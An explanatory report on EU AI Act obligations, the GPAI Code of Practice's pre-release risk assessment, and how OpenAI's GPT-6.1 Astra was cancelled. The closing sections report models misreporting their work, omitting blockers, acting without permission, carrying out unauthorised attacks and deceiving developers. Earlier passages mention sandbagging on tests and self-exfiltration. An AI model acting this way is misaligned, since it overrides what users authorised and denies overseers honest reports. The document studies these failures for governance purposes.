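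A customer that uses the chatbot for a high-risk purpose has duties too. An employer must assign competent people to oversee it, and must tell workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace. A recruiter must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved. Some customers must usually assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These are public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use the system to assess credit or price life and health insurance.

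### The duties and fines side by side

The table summarises Calder's position. "Who checks" refers to outside supervision unless it names Calder.

| Classification | Before release | After release | Who checks | Maximum fine for Calder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with transparency duties | Build in the AI notice and machine-readable marking | Keep both working | AI Office | €60 million |
| General-purpose model | Prepare the documentation, information for other companies, copyright policy and training summary; appoint an EU representative | Keep the documents up to date; cooperate with authorities | AI Office | €60 million |
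| Systemic-risk model | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and secure it (the Act gives no exact deadline for the assessment) | Continue managing risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | AI Office | €60 million |
| High-risk system | Test the chatbot; complete the documentation, quality system and conformity assessment; sign the declaration, add the CE marking and register | Monitor, keep logs, report incidents within 2 to 15 days, reassess after substantial changes | Calder before release, or an outside body for some biometric uses; the AI Office afterwards, with exceptions | €60 million |

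The maximum fine is the same in every row, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Calder, with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. A higher tier gives Calder more duties to breach but doesn't raise the maximum for each fine. Only the prohibited practices carry a higher maximum, at €35 million or 7% of turnover, which would be €140 million for Calder.

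The rules on fines also differ. The Commission can fine a model provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. Misleading the authorities about a system carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, while misleading the Commission about a model falls under the full 3% ceiling.

For small companies that break the system rules, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of revenue. Article 101, which covers models, makes no such exception. A start-up with €5 million in revenue could be fined at most €150,000 for selling a high-risk system without a conformity assessment, but in theory up to €15 million, a hundred times as much, for failing to publish a training summary. The Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine close to that maximum, because fines must be proportionate.

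### High-risk duties that need a fixed use

A chatbot with no fixed use can meet some of the duties for high-risk systems quite easily. Calder can log events, write procedures, protect its servers and add a stop button without knowing what a customer will ask. Other duties depend so heavily on the intended purpose that it is hard to see how a general chatbot could meet them.

Article 9 requires testing against measures and thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose". For recruitment, Calder could compare how often equally qualified applicants from different groups reach the shortlist, and decide in advance how large a gap it would accept. For exam marking, it might compare the chatbot's marks with those of experienced teachers. Neither result would show whether the chatbot can assess a borrower or sort emergency calls. If a company's chatbot counted as intended for all 25 entries in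 Annex III, the company would need a test programme for each.

The data rules cause a similar problem. Calder's data must be representative of the people on whom customers will use the chatbot, and must take account of the place and setting. A huge collection of web pages does not usefully represent job applicants in Portugal, and nobody can check all of it for errors. Article 10 helps a little by allowing a combination of data sets to meet the standard. Calder could add carefully chosen recruitment data for further training and testing, but this would not remove every bias the model had already learned.

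Accuracy means different things for different uses of a chatbot. A recruiter would learn almost nothing about the quality of a shortlist from a score of 94% on general knowledge questions. Oversight instructions also have to be specific to be useful, since a recruiter needs to know what might distort a ranking and a teacher needs to know which kinds of answer the chatbot marks badly.

Frequent updates would make all this harder. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If Calder replaces the model behind its chatbot every few months, each replacement could change the results for every high-risk use.

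Article 9 limits the task to risks that Calder can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so Calder would not have to prevent every bad decision by a careless recruiter. But this limit does not determine which uses Calder should test.

The most practical solution would be for Calder to offer a separate recruitment edition with its own instructions, test results and limits, and to consistently exclude high-risk uses of the general chatbot. Calder could then assess one use properly. A company that tried to certify a chatbot for every use in Annex III would probably produce little evidence despite extensive paperwork.

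### Where the model and high-risk duties overlap

Calder could reuse part of its work on the model. Both sets of rules require testing, technical documentation, incident reports and cybersecurity, so the same engineers could supply much of the evidence for both. Calder could also use its Article 53 description of the training process in the high-risk documentation, which must explain how it obtained, selected and cleaned its data.

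The duties overlap less than these headings suggest, because they address different dangers. An evaluation of whether the model helps with cyberattacks does not test whether the chatbot treats applicants with foreign names fairly. Cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model includes protecting the model and its physical infrastructure, for instance against theft, while for a high-risk system it focuses on attackers who try to change the system's behaviour or results.

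The deadlines for reporting serious incidents also differ. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A discriminatory shortlist could qualify, so Calder might have to report the same event under both the high-risk rules and Article 55. The high-risk rules would give it 15 days, while Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days.

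Article 9 lets a provider combine its risk management with procedures that other EU laws require. Neither Article 9 nor Article 55 provides for combining the two assessments under the AI Act itself. Calder could still keep one set of files but would have to show separately that they met each article's requirements.

### Who supervises after the Digital Omnibus

Calder would deal mainly with the AI Office. The Commission already had exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 75 so that the AI Office also has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. Until the high-risk rules begin,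 the AI Office's responsibility for these systems mostly covers prohibited practices and transparency.

This responsibility does not normally extend to Calder's customers. If a retailer uses Calder's chatbot to choose staff, the AI Office supervises Calder and a national authority supervises the retailer. If another firm builds its own recruitment product on Calder's model, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the product, even if the product uses the same model as the chatbot and almost identical software.

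Article 75 also leaves several kinds of system with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- AI related to products under the EU product laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices
- AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI that helps courts research or apply the law

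As the Slovenian communications regulator explains in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, national authorities supervise these systems instead of the AI Office.

The exceptions suit products with one use better than a general chatbot. If the Commission deemed Calder's chatbot to be intended for every Annex III use, its uses would include infrastructure and the courts. Article 75 does not make clear whether national authorities would then be responsible for the whole chatbot or only for those two areas. Companies that make general chatbots might therefore not have a single supervisor, even though the arrangement was meant to give them one.

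AI built into a very large online platform or search engine, or itself designated as one, would come under the AI Office by a separate route. Duties under the Digital Services Act would also apply.

The AI Office can demand information, order access to a system and explanations of how it works, inspect premises in the EU, and order a system off the market. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. To force Calder to cooperate on its chatbot, it could impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €270,000, for each day. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. If the AI Office declines, the national authority cannot take over the case.

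For models, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model, and ask its provider to reduce risks or withdraw it. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Calder would therefore probably receive questions from the AI Office well before any threat of a fine.

### Whether the Commission checks chatbots before sale

The omnibus made the Commission responsible for some checks before sale, but very few chatbots would need one. Article 75(1e) applies to high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision that already require an outside conformity assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU countries approve to assess products. The provider pays them directly.

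Calder's recruitment edition would not need outside assessment, because only biometric uses can require it under Annex III. A voice version sold to call centres to detect customers' emotions would be a high-risk biometric use. Calder could assess that version internally only if it had fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise a notified body would have to examine the documentation and quality system before release, and could run its own tests if it found Calder's tests unsatisfactory.

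A systemic-risk model does not need an outside certificate, even though a product built on it can need one, such as a voice product that guesses whether a caller is angry. Calder must notify the Commission of its model but does not need permission to release it, however dangerous the model may be.

### What compliance might cost

The main official cost estimates date from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. It expected the requirements to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and verification to add another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected customers to spend roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

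These figures drew on a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which broke each requirement into tasks and estimated the staff time and other expenses. The study estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company building one from nothing, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. That is far more than the cost per AI system, but a company can spread it over many products, and many companies already have part of a quality management system.

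The estimates are a poor guide to Calder's costs. They are based on a modest product with a known use, so they exclude the cost of testing one chatbot for recruitment, credit and exam marking, and of repeating the tests whenever the model changes. They also exclude the cost of complying with Articles 53 and 55, which lawmakers added later. Calder's paperwork costs for a single recruitment edition could plausibly stay near the official range, but certifying the general chatbot for many high-risk uses would cost much more.

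## The Code of Practice's procedure for assessing a model before release

The Act requires Calder to assess and reduce its model's systemic risks, but doesn't clearly require it to finish before release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. A provider that signs it, however, must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market, and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own standard.

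The Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, along with chapters on transparency and copyright that cover the basic duties of all model providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The Code has limited legal force. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. But the chapter's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal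 effect".

### The written framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce the risks of all its models. The framework has to contain:

- the points in development at which the company will run quick tests, for example after a certain amount of training compute
- the company's criteria for acceptable risk, with reasons
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk
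- a forecast of when it will have a model above the highest level that its existing models have reached
- the people responsible for managing risk
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model, and how

Several leading developers have similar documents under other names. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has compared the Code's requirements with several of these, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A newcomer such as Calder could start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. This template provides sample wording and leaves gaps for the company to fill.

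Calder must approve its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before release. Notification normally comes before a large training run starts, so the four-week deadline will usually come first, and Calder will have to choose its limits before it has a finished model to test. This makes it harder to set a limit just above the model's score.

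But Calder may change the framework later, including by raising a limit shortly before release, if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could enable an attack or accident, for example by making such a weapon easier to develop.
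- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter's examples include discrimination, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. Such a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale.

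Few risks to individual rights are likely to meet these criteria. A chatbot that ranks applicants with foreign names lower can do a lot of harm, but much weaker models can do the same, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the list of named risks for barely mentioning fundamental rights, and describes considerable tension over this during the negotiations.

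*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen while the Code was still a draft, raises a related objection. It argues that the draft confused the criteria for classifying a model with the risks its provider must then assess, and that once a model was in the systemic-risk class, there was no need to narrow its risks further by severity.

The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which gives the Code's drafters some support for leaving discrimination mostly to the rules for high-risk AI systems. But those rules may not cover a general chatbot.

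The chapter applies to models, not systems, but Calder still has to consider its chatbot. It has to account for the software and tools that people will foreseeably connect to the model, and the computation available when the model answers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the chapter's list of possible causes of risk also includes learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems, which are particularly relevant to agents.

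For each risk, Calder then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code does not specify how many. For cyber offence, Calder might write one in which the model lets criminals with little expertise break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records, and another in which it helps an already skilled team find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

### Testing and estimating cyber offence

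Calder begins with information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, research papers and interviews with hospital security staff. This helps it identify which parts of an attack are hardest for criminals, and therefore what to test.

The provider then has to evaluate the model with at least state-of-the-art methods. For example, it could let the model try to break into simulated company networks, or run an uplift study in which some novices attempt a simulated attack with the model's help and others without it. The evaluations must also include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of tasks finds only the abilities that testers thought to look for.

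Tests can easily underestimate a model's abilities. Testers may give it too little time or poor tools, or the model may refuse the task or recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be, and to give it the kind of tools it will have in real products. Testers should also get access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the chapter as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

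Next, Calder models how the attack would unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. For example, it might assume that 40 criminal groups a year try to attack European hospitals, that 5% succeed without the model and 10% with it, and that each successful attack causes €20 million in damage. The expected annual damage would be:

Without the model: 40 × 0.05 × €20 million = €40 million

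With the model: 40 × 0.10 × €20 million = €80 million

On these assumptions, the model adds €40 million a year to the expected damage. But if it also enabled another 40 groups to try, the expected damage would rise to €160 million, of which the model would account for €120 million. Calder can't know in advance how many new attackers there would be, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess.

The Code does not require a numerical estimate, so Calder may instead rate the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". These ratings are easier to defend than a number, mainly because they give the AI Office less to check.

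### When outsiders must test the model

Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and adequate information security. They must also not depend on Calder financially, operationally or managerially, so an evaluator that earned most of its income from Calder would be unlikely to qualify.

Calder does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already judged safe, or if Calder searched early enough and could not find anybody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, Calder has to explain this to the AI Office and treat the missing tests as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

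Calder should start at least two months before release to allow four weeks for the search and another four for the tests. If it starts late and finds nobody, it doesn't qualify for the exception.

The evaluators cannot veto the release. Their influence comes mainly from their reports, which Calder must give to the AI Office if the reports are available and confidentiality permits. After release, Calder must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

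### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable levels based on what a model can do. The chapter calls these "systemic risk tiers", but each signatory sets its own, and they are not legal classes. At least one level must be above what the model has reached, so that the signatory knows in advance what would count as more dangerous. For other systemic risks, the signatory may use different criteria if levels are unsuitable.

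Calder might define these levels for cyber offence:

| Level | Result in Calder's tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model takes over fewer than 10 of 20 simulated company networks | Ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | It takes over 10 or more | Filters against attack requests, and riskier functions only for vetted customers |
| 3 | It also takes over a network defended as well as a power company's | No release |

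Calder must add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and attackers can get around safeguards. Suppose it decides to treat a model as level 2 if the model can take control of seven or more networks. With standard settings, Calder's model takes control of six networks. With more time and the tools that a criminal group could plausibly build, it takes control of eight. Calder must use the higher result, because testers must match the attackers' abilities, so the model is at level 2.

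Calder therefore can't release the model with ordinary safeguards. It adds the filters, restricts the riskier functions and repeats the identification, analysis and decision steps. This time, testers also try to get attack requests past the filters. If they succeed easily, Calder has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. If the filters work well enough, and the other risks and the overall risk are acceptable, Calder may release the model.

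A competitor could start level 2 at 15 networks and use a margin of three, which would put the cutoff at 12. The same model could then go on sale with ordinary safeguards, since its result of eight is well below that. The competitor would have to justify its limit to the AI Office, but the Code contains no number to check it against.

The rule covers further development and use as well as release. If a half-trained model already posed an unacceptable risk inside the company, Calder would have to reduce that risk before continuing.

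Some companies want an exception that would let them develop a more capable model if a competitor had already deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office and signatories discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026. A second dangerous model may add less harm than the first, but if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

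The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Even that seems lenient, because the Code's rule on proceeding with a model has no exception for competitors' actions.

### Safeguards and security

Calder can choose its safeguards, but they have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The chapter's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving users access in stages. The safeguards must also suit the way Calder releases the model. Filters on Calder's own servers would do little if it published the parameters, because anyone could then run the model without the filters.

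Calder also has to protect the model against theft. It sets a security goal specifying which attackers it expects to withstand. At a minimum, the goal must cover an outside group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. It must also cover insiders, which under the Code include AI models, since a model could try to copy itself out of the company. Foreign governments are not part of the explicit minimum, but Calder has to include them if it expects them to attack.

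The security measures are much more specific than the rules on acceptable risk. Calder has to keep a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encrypt the parameters as appropriate, run background checks on employees with access, and isolate the model from other software. It may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable model is freely available to download, presumably because an attacker would gain little by stealing the less capable one. As open models improve, the exemption will cover more of the weaker models above the compute threshold.

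### Lighter rules for similar models

Calder may later want to sell a smaller, cheaper version of its model. Under the Code, it can skip part of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full process or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. Calder must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

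The smaller model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- Calder does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause that harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

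A version with extra training in programming might therefore qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyber offence. For each risk where it qualifies, Calder does not need to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If it qualifies for every identified risk, Calder also does not need to update the Model Report every six months. Calder still has to identify risks, run benchmarks and send the AI Office a Model Report, including evidence that the comparison is valid.

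These rules save work where a full assessment would probably add little. But a small increase in ability does not disqualify a model if it does not materially raise the risk, and the Code does not make clear whether a model that qualified despite such an increase can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, several small increases could add up to a substantial one without any outside tests. If the reference model loses its status, Calder has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

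### Who is responsible inside the company

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) focuses on these roles because it found that they needed the most clarification. It compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for companies.

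- **Oversight** means supervising how the company manages risk. A board committee or another suitable independent body can do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who can delegate parts of it to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** includes carrying out risk assessments. It goes to an executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer.
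- **Assurance** means checking for the board whether the whole arrangement works. A head of internal audit could do this, with outside help where appropriate.

For cyber offence, Calder's head of research could be responsible for managing the risk, the chief risk officer could have the model tested, and a board committee could supervise both. Calder may organise this differently, but under the Code a company with this structure is presumed to have met the requirement to define responsibilities. Calder must also give these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

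The structure makes the people who build the model responsible for its risks, and has someone who is not responsible for its development check them. But the chapter does not specify who makes the final decision to release a model, and it gives the chief risk officer no veto. A chief executive could overrule the chief risk officer, as long as the company still concluded that the risks were acceptable. Calder must describe in the Model Report how it reached the release decision.

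### The Model Report and its deadline

Calder must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies releasing the model. In it, Calder must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe the model, the model's safeguards and their limits, all relevant test results and the changes Calder plans over the next six months. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of what the testers entered and what the model produced. The AI Office can request more samples.

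The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers Calder to be acting in good faith, Calder may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. In that case, Calder must provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for release and any developments that could change the wider risk landscape.

With this extension, the public could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. Even without the extension, the provider can submit the report on the day of release, because the AI Office does not have to approve it first.

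The table assumes that Calder notifies the Commission on 1 October 2027 and releases its model on 1 February 2028.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Calder's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release | 29 October 2027 |
| Complete the full assessment | Before release | Before 1 February 2028 |
| Provide the Model Report | By release | 1 February 2028 |
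| Provide the full report after a permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | 22 February 2028 |
| Provide the first regular update, if the report was on time | Within six months | 1 August 2028 |
| Review the framework | Within 12 months of release | 1 February 2029 |

The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from the summaries.

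### Updates after release

Calder has to keep monitoring the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and analysis of how customers use it. According to CADE, the AI Office explained at the July 2026 meeting how usage data can complement tests done before release.

Calder must update the Model Report within a reasonable time if something seriously undermines the case for release, such as a serious incident, a better testing method or evidence that criminals have found a way around the filters. The rule is stricter for changes Calder makes itself. If letting the chatbot run programs on customers' computers materially changed what the model could do, Calder would have to complete a new assessment and update the report before offering the function.

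The regular six-month update applies only to a company's most capable models. Calder can skip the update if the model has not changed or if another model will become Calder's most capable in less than a month.

### Companies that grade themselves

The Code sets the steps, but Calder chooses its scenarios, tests, risk levels and safety margin, and then judges whether it has passed. It has to justify these choices, but the standard is often just that they are "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management.

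In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies present value judgements as technical ones. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted the model's refusals of dangerous requests as successes, as though the model could have done the tasks. This is a cautious way to measure capability, but it still involves a choice about whether overestimating or underestimating capability is worse.

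OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment (how well its goals match what people intend) as the main safeguard. More testing could show how reliable that safeguard is, but not how much remaining risk the public should accept.

Companies assess their own models, but the AI Office sees their frameworks and Model Reports, normally without redactions, and can evaluate a model itself. The effectiveness of this oversight depends on whether the Office has enough experts to challenge a company's reasoning. When the Code came out, the chairs who drafted the chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years.

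The main defence of the Code's approach is that fixed limits would be premature. Martino Lena accepts this and considers it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. Lena proposes instead that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make value judgements, and that companies explain their choice at each one. The AI Office could then compare the companies' choices and challenge the outliers.

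The defence is convincing for test scores but less so for outcomes. A limit of ten simulated networks could become meaningless within a year if developers trained their models on similar networks, or if new tools made the same models much more effective. But the Commission could, for instance, ban the release of any model that lets a novice shut down a hospital, and allow the tests for this to change. Martino Lena's proposal would make a lax limit easier to notice, but a company could still choose one and explain why.

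### Who has signed

The number of full signatories has fallen slightly since the Code began. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, at the start of August 2025. The European Commission's September 2026 list has 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller companies, to which the Safety and Security chapter applies only if they release a systemic-risk model. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

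Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, after announcing that it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). According to TechInformed, xAI called the rest of the Code "overreach". It has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that do not sign have to persuade the AI Office that their own methods meet the Act's requirements.

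The European Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would not accuse signatories of breaking the Act if they had not implemented every commitment immediately, and would treat them as acting in good faith. That promise expired when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety work matched the Code.

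According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are putting it into practice.

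## Pre-release testing of GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which leaves each company to judge its own models against limits it has chosen. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved worse in tests than its predecessor, while Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 after rating its risk as low. Both decisions relied on alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Such tests are hard to interpret, partly because recent models often detect signs that they are being tested.

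### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

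The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less consistently honest with users about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

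These faults are worse in combination. Suppose an employee asks an agent to correct spelling mistakes in a customer database, and the agent also deletes records without permission. An honest report would at least let the employee restore them, but if the agent reports only the spelling corrections, the employee has no reason to check for missing records.

Jain added that the model had improved on "model laziness", according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The improvement and the overreach may be related, because training that rewards a model for finishing tasks also rewards it for getting past obstacles, including deliberate limits. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether this happened here.

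OpenAI also does not appear to have published any scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. The best available guide to its tests is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the previous model, dated 3 September. OpenAI tested whether that model respected warnings, whether it misreported its programming work and what it told users when its search tool was broken. Another test gave the model a difficult hacking problem and a honeypot, a weakness planted as bait, to see whether it would leave the bait alone. OpenAI also used its internal Codex traffic to simulate how the model would behave in everyday use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the evaluation company Apollo Research also ran alignment tests. OpenAI probably ran many of the same internal tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, since Jain compared it directly with its predecessor.

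### A perfect score that did not generalise

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is another example of how little a single good result can establish. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported results from a new test inspired by the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the finished product. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model".

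On the day that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published much less favourable results for GPT-6 Astra. In the institute's simulations, the model carried out a range of unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it even created fake identities to deceive software developers.

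The two results are compatible because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI's test showed that GPT-6 Astra had stopped doing something similar to what had gone wrong before, but it could not show that the model would stay within its limits when it had a different kind of incentive to exceed them.

Testing can also miss rare misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent attempts, its true rate of misbehaviour in that situation could still be about 3%, which would be a serious problem for a product that performs millions of tasks.

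### Who made the decision

OpenAI made the decision itself, and it does not appear to have said which person or committee had final authority. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* describes its usual procedure. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards for each model. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. But the framework mainly covers dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI may not have followed the same procedure for a failure in alignment tests.

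Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company had strong commercial reasons to release the model. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor under the same pressure might decide differently. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

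Jackson's argument about incentives is strong, and one responsible decision does little to counter it. Outsiders also can't check that decision, because they know that a model failed but not by how much, or what score would have been good enough.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled. It had said in September that it would keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version produced by pre-training, and build later GPT-6 models on it while working on the safety failings. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be the cancelled model with different further training, although OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

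According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress on one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

The evidence on the other problem, honesty, is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, on a page about "blocker deception", that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it, too, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra's lapses may well have been much milder, but nobody outside the company can tell without the cancelled model's scores.

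OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, without changing the model itself. Another company that builds its own agent on the model would not automatically have those instructions, so its customers could encounter more omissions than Codex users do. OpenAI's assessment under the Code should therefore also cover agents that lack the instructions.

The capability ratings appear to explain little of the difference between the two decisions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating means OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before release, and a Critical rating means it must also do so during development. Neither rating forbids release. OpenAI was thus willing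 to sell a model with very dangerous abilities behind safeguards, but not one it couldn't trust to follow instructions and report honestly. This makes some sense, because filters can block a criminal's request but are less useful when the model itself exceeds its instructions during legitimate work.

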